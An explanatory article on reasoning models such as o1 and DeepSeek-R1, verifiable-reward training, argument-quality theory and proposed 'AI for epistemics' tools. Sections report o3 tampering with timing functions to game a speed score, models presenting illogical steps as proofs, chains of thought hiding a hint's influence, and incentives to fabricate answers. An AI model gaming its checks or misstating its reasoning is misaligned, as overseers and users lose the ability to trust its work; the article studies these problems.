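# Reasoning models and automated argument evaluation

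## What it takes to evaluate an argument

Automated argument evaluation uses software to judge whether an argument's conclusion follows, whether its premises deserve belief, and how well it stands up to objections. Computational linguists have worked on parts of this task since the late 1990s. Interest widened from late 2024, when OpenAI released o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1. Both are reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The training problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, had checkable answers, and the models became very good at such problems. Their success revived an older hope for an AI that checks arguments, states positions at their strongest and audits analyses. This hope depends on skill in mathematics and programming carrying over to questions on which informed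 people disagree and nobody has an answer key, which it may not do.

### The jobs inside one evaluation

An argument, in the definition from which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) starts, consists of premises and a conclusion that they support. Here is a short one about public policy:

> The government should subsidize preschool. Children from poor families do better at school later if they attended preschool, their parents often cannot pay the fees, and a government ought to give poor children the start their parents cannot afford.

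An evaluator must first reconstruct this argument by restating it as explicit premises, a conclusion and the links between them. The passage puts its conclusion first and leaves unclear how the three reasons combine. They support the conclusion only together, since the benefits of preschool give a government no reason to pay for it unless parents cannot pay and governments have a duty to do so. Ordinary grammar often hides such structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries", which can mean that they are paying a visit to dignitaries or that they are dignitaries on a visit. Different conclusions follow from each reading.

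The premise about duty also needs interpretation. Read strictly, it obliges a government to fund anything that helps poor children at school and that their parents cannot afford. The conclusion then follows, at least for families who cannot pay, but the premise is hard to believe because it would require the government to fund a private tutor for every poor child. On a looser reading, a government only has some reason to help. Most people would accept that, but the conclusion no longer follows with certainty, because the government may have better reasons to spend the money elsewhere. So whether the weak point is in a premise or in the inference depends on the evaluator's reading. Philosophers recommend charity, which means preferring the reading that makes the argument better, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry that too much charity becomes "logical paternalism",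 in which the evaluator replaces the author's argument with a better one.

Testing the premises takes different skills. Anyone can compare fees with family incomes, but no study can establish the premise about duty. Testing the claim about later schooling requires studies that follow children for years, and a careful reader will ask whether families who choose preschool differ from those who do not.

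The evaluator must then find the best objection, which may not dispute anything in the passage. For example, a critic might say that spending the same money on primary-school teachers would help the same children more. That critic can accept all three premises, loosely read, and still reject the conclusion. The evaluator has to bring this objection in from outside the passage, and there is no natural point at which to stop looking for others. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, acknowledge that the possible objections to an argument could be infinite in number, so they ask only whether it rebuts the ones its author could have anticipated.

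The last step in evaluating an argument is to judge how much it should change a reader's beliefs. That judgment depends on all the earlier steps and on what the reader already believed.

### Validity, soundness and strength

Part of evaluating an argument is checking whether it is valid and sound. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have false premises, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives roughly this example: every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion must be true. Because validity depends on form, a computer can check a derivation once someone has written it in a formal language, but judging soundness also requires knowledge of the world.

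Most arguments outside mathematics are meant to make their conclusion probable, not to guarantee it. They are inductively strong when their premises do so. *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory* (Ivanova and Gubelmann, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who sees an "Organic" sticker on an orange and concludes that the orange was grown organically and carries less pesticide. In an ordinary shop this is a good argument, although it is not valid, since someone may have put the sticker on the wrong fruit. The paper also gives an example of a sound but useless argument, "all cats are mammals, therefore all cats are mammals". Soundness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good argument.

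Inductive arguments are also awkward to check because one more fact can undermine them, such as that this shop has a record of mislabeling fruit. The point about primary-school teachers does the same to the preschool argument. Adding premises to a valid argument, by contrast, cannot make it invalid, at least in classical logic. A checker can therefore certify a proof from the text alone, but doing the same for a policy argument requires information from outside the text.

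Even a valid argument passes on the doubts that attach to its premises. Take the strict reading of the preschool argument and a reader who is 80 percent confident of each premise. If the premises are independent of one another, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. If they are not independent it could be as low as 40 percent. The reader finds every step persuasive and still gets, from this argument alone, little better than a coin toss. (The conclusion may of course have other support.)

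### Logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality

Researchers who build software to assess arguments mostly use a wider notion of quality. Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed theories from Aristotle onwards and arranged them into fifteen dimensions: an overall rating, three main dimensions, and eleven narrower ones under those.

| Main dimension | The question for the rater | Narrower dimensions |
|---|---|---|
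| Logical (cogency) | Are the premises believable, relevant to the conclusion and enough to support it? | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
| Rhetorical (effectiveness) | Does the text persuade its audience? | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectical (reasonableness) | Does the text help to resolve the issue in a way its audience can accept? | Acceptability to the audience, contribution to a resolution, rebuttal of foreseeable counterarguments |

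Cogency requires premises that are "acceptable", meaning rationally worthy of belief, whereas soundness requires true premises. Acceptability is a sensible standard because nobody in a live dispute can simply look up which premises are true. But it also depends on the audience, so people can disagree about whether a premise is acceptable.

Three experts rated 304 short texts from debate websites on all fifteen dimensions, using a scale from 1 to 3, and they often disagreed. Depending on the dimension, all three gave the same score to between 17 and 45 percent of the texts. For overall quality, the two raters who agreed best reached 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three agreed most often on the rebuttal of counterarguments, because few of the texts rebutted anything. On that dimension, 231 texts got a 1 from most of the raters, and only one got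 a 3 from most of them.

Raters also probably do not keep the dimensions apart. Ivanova and Gubelmann reexamined these ratings and found that one of the three experts gave the same score to each logical dimension and its dialectical counterpart more than 80 percent of the time. In another dataset, one annotator scored logic and dialectic identically in 84 percent of cases. They argue that nobody can judge a lone argument dialectically without knowing whom it addresses, so raters imagine an audience. They propose moving acceptability out of logic. That seems right, though "logical quality" would then cover less than most people want from a checker.

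Some of the disagreement comes from the raters themselves. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of the field, treats rating argument quality as a prime example of a subjective task, in which people with different values and life experiences will reach conflicting verdicts. In *Arguing with Arguments* (2023), the philosopher Harvey Siegel accepts that there are several legitimate ways to assess arguments but gives priority to the epistemic one, by which an argument is good to the extent that its premises warrant belief in its conclusion, whether or not it persuades. People who want an argument checked presumably have this standard in mind, but much of the available data measures something else. For example, Wachsmuth and colleagues say that one well-known set of crowd ratings for "convincingness" really reflects rhetorical effect.

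### Three kinds of question

The difficulty of evaluation depends heavily on how anyone could find out that an answer is right.

Mathematical and programming questions have a checking procedure that all parties accept. Each step of a proof must preserve truth, and a proof checker can confirm that it does. A programmer can run code against tests. Developers also use automatic checks of this kind to supply the reward when they train a reasoning model.

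Contested empirical questions have a true answer but no agreed way of reaching it. Whether preschool improves the later schooling of poor children is a matter of fact, but researchers must infer the answer from samples or argue for the best explanation of mixed evidence, and competent people can interpret the same evidence differently. Time settles some of these questions, such as whether a forecast of next year's enrollment is right.

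Normative questions are about what someone ought to do or value, and people who disagree about them may share no test for judging the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that argument tends to produce consensus only where people already agree on a good deal, above all on what counts as a legitimate argument or compelling evidence. Without that agreement, they may end up further apart than they began.

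Policy arguments, like the preschool one, mix these kinds of claim. A model might evaluate the claim about schooling well but be unreliable on the claim about duty.

Checking whether an evaluator prefers arguments whose conclusions are known to be true is not a reliable test of how well it evaluates arguments, because a good argument can have a false conclusion and a bad argument can have a true one. A prosecutor may assemble evidence that makes guilt by far the best explanation, and the defendant may still be innocent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a bad argument with a true conclusion: every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lived at the Vatican, so John Paul II was a pope. The same reasoning would imply that a gardener who lived at the Vatican was a pope. The encyclopedia uses the example to show that a flaw in an argument is not a reason to reject its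 conclusion.

A known answer helps when a valid argument has a false conclusion, because the evaluator then knows that at least one premise is false. This doesn't work for inductive arguments, which can have true premises and a false conclusion. Knowing the answer can also do harm, since people are worst at spotting fallacies in arguments for what they already believe. Rating an argument is therefore a different task from answering a question, and a high score on questions with known answers is at best indirect evidence of skill at rating arguments.

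### Machine argument analysis before September 2024

Early work on argument in artificial intelligence began with logic. In 1980 Raymond Reiter published a system for reasoning with defaults, which *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence* (van Eemeren et al., 2014) explains using his example of birds. From the fact that something is a bird, the system concludes that it flies, but it no longer draws that conclusion if the fact that the bird is a penguin is added. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung introduced a more abstract framework that ignores the content of arguments. It records only which arguments attack which, and works out which sets of arguments can defend themselves against every attack. These systems modeled how objections defeat arguments, but a person had to supply the arguments already formalized.

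Argument mining aims to extract arguments from ordinary text. *Automated Evaluation for Student Argumentative Writing* (2022) describes the usual steps, in which a program finds the argumentative spans of text, labels each as a claim or a premise, links the related ones, and marks each link as support or attack. According to *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020), researchers tried this on legal documents, student essays and public comments on proposed regulations, then on Wikipedia and the open web. Human annotators can do these tasks fairly consistently. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) reports that when Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych had 90 essays annotated in 2014, agreement reached 0.72 for the components and 0.81 for the relations between them. Both figures are higher than the 0.51 for overall quality, which suggests that people agree more readily on an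 argument's structure than on its quality, though the comparison is loose because essays are tidier than debate-site posts.

The most ambitious system of the period was IBM's Project Debater, begun in 2012. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes its four modules. One searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence on the motion and classified which side each supported. Another held general-purpose arguments, many written by hand, such as the argument that bans create black markets. A rebuttal module listed claims the opponent might make, detected those that came up in the opponent's speech and matched them with replies. The last module grouped the chosen material into speeches. None of the four tested whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

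In February 2019, Project Debater debated Harish Natarajan, a champion human debater, on whether to subsidize preschool. The winner would be whoever brought more of the audience to their side. Since 79 percent already favored subsidies, Project Debater could gain at most 21 percent, while Natarajan could gain up to 87 percent, so such a vote is a poor measure of the arguments themselves. According to a Nature Asia press summary, the system was "yet to win a debate" by the time of the 2021 paper. In a broader trial over 78 motions, crowd raters scored its opening speeches higher than those of every other automatic system but lower than those of human experts. Its mistakes were often failures to see what a dispute was about, as when it brought up livestock in response to a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination.

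Slonim and colleagues thought the difficulty was more fundamental than engineering. They placed debate outside the "comfort zone" of AI, partly because debates, unlike chess and Go, often have no clear winner, which leaves reinforcement learning without a clear outcome to reward.

Language models soon made much of this machinery unnecessary for writing arguments. Project Debater had beaten a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but GPT-2's successors could produce a fluent case for either side of almost any motion. They were less dependable at evaluating arguments. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, describe the results of earlier studies as mixed: GPT-3 and Google's PaLM-2 could assess some aspects of quality well, while GPT-3.5 ranked arguments worse than smaller systems built for the purpose. They then tested whether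 twelve freely downloadable models, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (around 2024), could pick the better of two arguments. The best model agreed with human choices at 0.493 on Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one crowd worker had judged each pair, so nobody knows how closely a second person would have matched those choices.

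## How training on checkable answers produces a reasoning model

Researchers call training on automatically checked answers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. OpenAI published o1's test scores but little about its training. DeepSeek published much more about R1's training, so the account below follows *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

### One round of training

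Training starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text and can already solve some problems. DeepSeek's had read 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek put each training problem into a short template asking for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The reasoning part is the model's chain of thought. A round of training then goes like this:

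1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. DeepSeek took 16 for each problem and worked on 32 problems at a time.
2. A program checks every answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with an answer key, and in programming it runs the code against test cases.
3. Correct answers earn a reward and incorrect ones do not. (DeepSeek added a smaller matter, a reward for using the tags properly, which the example below leaves out.)
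4. An update to the model makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely in future, and the others less likely.

The strength of the push in step 4 depends on a quantity called the advantage. For answer number i, with reward r_i, it is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

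If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

An older method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. DeepSeek avoided the need for a second model by comparing each answer's reward with those of the other answers in its group. It also limited how much one update could change the model, and penalized the model for diverging from a reference copy, which was replaced every 400 steps.

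Nobody shows the model a worked solution during this process. The score of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for high-school students, still rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often.

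Researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds ability or makes existing ability more dependable, since its updates can only strengthen answers that the model already gives occasionally. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) reviews the evidence for both views. The gap between the base model and the trained model often narrows when both get the same number of attempts at a problem, which suggests that training mostly helps the model choose among solutions it could already produce. But some longer training runs have produced solutions that did not appear in samples from the base model. Tu and colleagues also found that several widely cited gains shrank or vanished once they gave both models the same number of attempts and the same version of the test, though they still regard RLVR as effective where answers can be checked.

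### What OpenAI and DeepSeek reported

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which compared it with the company's earlier model GPT-4o. On the AIME, o1 averaged 74 percent with one attempt per problem, against 12 percent for GPT-4o. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th. o1 also beat experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, though OpenAI cautioned that this did not make it more capable than those experts in every respect. o1's accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time spent on each question.

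These tests have answer keys, but OpenAI also tried open-ended prompts. It showed human trainers anonymized answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, and asked which they preferred. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it in some tasks that were mainly about language. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* (2024), in the newsletter The Batch, reports that they preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing". Preferences are a weak measure of reasoning, since the trainers may simply have liked GPT-4o's style. Even so, o1-preview's advantage was largest in the kinds of work that come closest to having checkable answers.

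DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The training run described above had produced an earlier model, R1-Zero, whose output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then applied RLVR with an extra reward for keeping to one language, trained on further examples that included writing, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning. That last stage scored helpfulness and harmlessness with reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer.

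DeepSeek published scores after each training stage, and they show what each kind of reward improved. The first RLVR stage raised the AIME score from 59.0 to 74.0 percent. On two tests of general helpfulness, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and the ArenaHard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The last stage raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, but raised AIME by less than two points. These scores are weak evidence about reasoning on contested questions, but they give no reason to assume that whatever improves mathematics improves everything else.

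DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. A reward model may allow shortcuts that a fixed rule would not. *DeepSeek-R1* says that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that extending pure reinforcement learning to such tasks "remains an open challenge". Judging a policy argument presents the same difficulty. Developers have since tried using written rubrics and judge models as rewards for such tasks.

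### From answer keys to proof checkers

OpenAI has since deprecated o1, and AI has moved on from exam questions to problems that nobody had solved. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. There was no answer key to check the proof against, but it was written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

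A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that the proof is valid. They tested the proof's validity with several independently written proof checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which a second checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

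People could therefore know that the proof was correct before they understood it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explaining it in ordinary mathematical language, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Software can now handle one part of argument evaluation, checking whether the conclusion follows, without anyone having to trust the person or AI that wrote the argument.

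The first of the four checks still required human judgment, because experts in Lean and number theory had to read the formal statement and agree that it matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A formal version of the preschool argument would need the same agreement about every premise, and Lean could not determine which reading of the premise about duty the author meant.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

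DeepSeek's training checked only the final result against an answer key, whereas a proof checker examines every step. Suppose one of the two correct answers in the group of eight came from a sound derivation and the other from two mistakes that cancelled out. Both have an advantage of +1.73. Because the formula gives each answer a single number, the update makes the mistakes more likely along with everything else in the second answer. A careful derivation with a slip in its last line gets −0.58, the same as a nonsensical answer.

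Sound reasoning reaches the right result more often than unsound reasoning, so training on many problems should make it more common, and the rise in scores suggests that it does. But this training does not remove a bad step that rarely leads to a wrong answer. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it believed human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. It also chose not to have another model score the reasoning steps, because it had seen such scoring lead to reward hacking in large training runs.

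Bad steps of this kind occur in practice. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave leading models hard competition problems in mathematics. In some solutions, the models reached the correct answer through a plainly illogical step and presented the result as if it were proved. The researchers counted a case only if the same model called the step illogical when shown it separately. This is mildly encouraging for automated checking, because a model can apparently catch an error when asked to look for one, even if it made the same error while solving the problem.

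Models can also exploit the check itself. OpenAI released o3, a successor to o1, in April 2025. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) summarizes tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that o3 tried reward hacking in roughly 1 percent of its task attempts. When asked to make a computation run faster, o3 instead tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time.

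An AI's good record of correct verdicts therefore does not guarantee that the reasons it gives are sound. This may not matter much to someone who only needs a mathematical result. But someone who asks for an evaluation of an argument usually wants to know where the argument goes wrong, so a correct verdict with a bad explanation does not give them what they need.

### Why guessing pays

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model knew the answer or guessed it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero.

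The same arithmetic applies to training with an answer key. In the group of eight, "I don't know" would have had the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.58, so the update would have made it less likely. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contained fabrications.

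They propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions set a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure should then abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and the same model should answer because its expected score is 0.6 points.

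OpenAI's own figures from 2025 show the kind of behavior that this incentive would produce. On PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people, the system card gives these results:

| Model | Correct | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 answered correctly more often than o1, but it also made up answers about twice as often. Both columns appear to be shares of all the questions. If so, o1 left 37 percent of the questions unanswered and o3 only 8 percent, and of the questions each model answered, o1 got about a quarter wrong and o3 over a third. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and said that the cause needed more research. On SimpleQA, a larger test of short factual questions, the fabrication rates were closer, at 44 percent for o1 and 51 percent for o3.

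Tu and colleagues present a similar comparison for DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model as R1, left 480 questions unanswered on a factual test, while R1 left 81. On the questions that both attempted, R1 was more accurate (34.6 percent against 27.5 percent), and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better. R1's accuracy was modest on the questions that only it attempted. The drop in unanswered questions could also have causes other than RLVR, because in a pair of smaller models the number fell from 1,136 to 102 after ordinary training on examples of R1's reasoning, without reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the questions that both smaller models attempted fell slightly.

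These models are old, and the exact rates will not hold for current ones. The incentive remains wherever the scoring is unchanged, and it matters a good deal for contested questions, where "the evidence does not settle this" is often the best verdict available. The fact that a model reached a verdict is therefore not a sign that the evidence was sufficient. The penalty could work for forecasts, but it would be hard to use in training on contested questions, because somebody must know which answers are wrong before deducting points for them.

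### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A chain of thought can contain good reasons that had no influence on the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out four conditions for faithfulness in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The stated steps must make a difference to the answer, and the answer must depend on them and not on some other cause. The explanation must mention every critical cause, though not every internal computation. Finally, the steps must meet the relevant standards of correct reasoning. This last condition doesn't fit with the others, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning.

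Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once with a suggested answer in the prompt. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. When Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this share better than model size did.

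Young also searched for keywords in the two parts of each response. About 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognize the influence and then suppress it. But the final answers may omit the hint simply because they are short and nobody had asked for a list of influences. Keyword counts are also crude. When Young classified the same 10,276 responses by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The gap matters whatever its cause, because users may see only the final answer. With o1, for example, OpenAI hid the chain of thought and displayed a model-written summary.

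Sometimes the hint shapes the reasoning itself. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model produced a multi-step derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. People who tell a model which side of a dispute they favor give it a similar hint.

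Planted hints are artificial, so other researchers have looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts. Arcuschin and colleagues asked fifteen models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and then the reverse. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, it compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked the reverse, it usually answered no again, this time arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each answer looks reasonable alone, so a reader has to compare them to notice that the model changed its standard.

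By a strict criterion, GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in 13.5 percent of the pairs, the highest rate among the models. Reasoning models had far lower rates, with 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some cases may be innocent, since different wording can lead a model to recall different facts. The low rates are reassuring about simple factual comparisons, but they do not transfer directly to evaluating arguments, where there are many more standards to choose from and a switch between them is harder to notice.

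*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by editing the prompt and checking whether the behavior changes. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small model with its reasoning switched on, to pick two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

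Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful models are, and a chain of thought that leaves something out may still be accurate in what it includes. They also describe a model that added 36 and 59 partly with a kind of internal lookup table but, when asked how, described the digit-carrying method taught in school. That description was wrong about the model's process, but anyone could have used it to check the sum.

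The same holds for many reasons an AI might give about an argument. Suppose it calls the preschool argument weak because the studies compared families who chose preschool with families who did not. A reader can check this in the studies. If it is true, the objection stands, even if the model only looked for it because the user had sounded skeptical. Faithfulness matters more for the overall verdict, because that depends on how much weight the model gave each consideration and on what it left out, and a reader cannot check either by reading the reasons more closely.

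A user can test what influences a model's verdict by editing the prompt, for example by swapping the order of two arguments, removing an author's name or reversing the opinion stated in the question, and seeing whether the verdict changes. One comparison is not enough, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt, and a full investigation of one behavior, with 5 to 15 such edits, cost about one to two dollars.

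## The proposals for AI that checks, steelmans and audits

Few readers will run a prompt thirty times to see whether a model's verdict on an argument changes. Since 2024, a small network of researchers and funders has proposed tools that would do this kind of work for them, as well as map arguments, criticize drafts and check citations. They call the field "AI for epistemics", meaning AI that helps people work out what is true. Many of these researchers and funders come from AI safety, which has shaped what they want the tools for.

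### Understanding and building

*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* sets out Lukas Finnveden's case for the field. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay on August 23, 2024, twenty days before OpenAI announced o1. Finnveden contrasts AI useful for "understanding", such as forecasting, policy development and philosophy, with AI useful for "building" new technology, such as coding and biological research. He would like understanding to advance faster relative to building, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands and better understanding might reduce that risk. He says he is not confident of this.

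Anyone who wants to speed up understanding without speeding up technology, or the reverse, needs the two to differ in some useful way. Finnveden names four differences and grants exceptions to all of them. People who build technology usually get better feedback on whether something works, and precise mathematical models help them more. Their work also divides more easily into specialized parts, whereas understanding draws on messy evidence from many disciplines. Political bias is a bigger problem for understanding. The difference in feedback became much more important after o1, because RLVR needs feedback that a program can give, so it appears to favor building technology.

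He bases his strategic case on what he calls "unforced errors". He argues that nearly everyone with power would prefer that AI not take over, but many of them underestimate the risk. His estimate of the probability of a takeover would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He also argues for starting early. People who reason badly have trouble telling which methods would help them reason better, so a good or bad start may reinforce itself. People may also accept a new method more readily before they learn that it contradicts their views.

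Much of this depends on whether decision-makers listen. Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which builds tools for forecasting and decision analysis, favors this kind of AI. But in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), he suggests that bad major decisions come more often from conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness than from a lack of intelligence, and that someone has often already recommended the right course. He guesses that improving an organization's overall strategy by 20 percent might add only half a percent to its profits. Finnveden's estimate concerns what would happen if people held accurate beliefs, but a tool can only offer such beliefs to people who consult it.

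One of the projects Finnveden most wanted was a set of experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth when answers are hard to verify, and which ways of breaking an argument into parts help people check it. He proposed running the experiments on forecasts of events one to twelve months ahead. Researchers would tell different AI systems to reason in different ways, then see which ways produced better forecasts. They might learn, for example, that arguments from analogy tend to do badly. People could then apply such lessons to forecasts decades ahead, which nobody can wait to check. He wanted people to be able to understand the lessons, because if nobody knows why a prompt improves forecasts for the next month, they have no reason to trust it for the next century.

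Finnveden would run a second version in which some of the AIs try to mislead people as subtly as they can. If people who take advice from these AIs make terrible forecasts and do not notice, they cannot rely on noticing a dishonest adviser in real use either. He thought these experiments urgent because they involve people. Researchers may one day train an AI only on old documents and ask it to "predict" events that have already happened, but they cannot make a person forget the last three years.

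Finnveden also warned developers about two kinds of project that could be wasted work. The first is an elaborate tool that makes up for a model's weaknesses, which may be worthless once a better model comes out. This follows from the "bitter lesson", an observation in AI research that methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The second is an improvement that AI companies will make anyway, such as agents that can work for longer. He advised people to work instead on things like the automatic production of forecasting questions, which become more useful as computing power grows.

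### What each tool would take in and give back

Gooen's essay, published on February 14, 2025, describes the most ambitious product, an "AI intellectual" that would take a broad question, such as which public companies should fire their chief executives, and return an analysis and a judgment. People would learn to trust it based on its track record. Gooen thought developers could build such systems by combining existing models with better prompts and supporting software. He expected early versions to be mediocre but useful for some things, as driver assistance was long before cars drove themselves.

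Others proposed narrower tools. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Raymond Douglas and Ben Goldhaber prepared a list of ideas, *Hackathon categories*, for a one-day hackathon held in 2025 by the funding platform Manifund and the AI research assistant company Elicit. That December, Forethought's *Design Sketches* proposed more tools and estimated what they would cost to run.

| Tool | Takes in | Gives back | Described in |
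|---|---|---|---|
| Argument parser | A written text | Its assumptions, evidence, inferences and conclusions, including unstated ones | *Hackathon categories* |
| Honest friend | A draft | The most damaging criticisms of it, kindly put | *Hackathon categories* |
| Crux finder | Separate conversations with two people who disagree | A summary of both views and the likely source of the disagreement | *Hackathon categories* |
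| Rhetoric highlighting | A text and the works it cites | Highlights on misleading passages, with one-line explanations | Forethought |
| Reliability tracking | A public figure's past statements | Scores for factual claims, predictions and promises | Forethought |
| Epistemic virtue evaluations | An AI model | Scores for calibration, bias, flattery, precision and the like | Forethought |

The argument parser would do the reconstruction that argument-mining researchers had worked on for years. According to *Hackathon categories*, pasting a text into a strong model with a suitable prompt already gets "pretty far". A good version would also show where the text is ambiguous, which matters for cases like the premise about a government's duty in the preschool argument. A great version would check the facts behind the assumptions and catch tricks such as a word that changes meaning halfway through.

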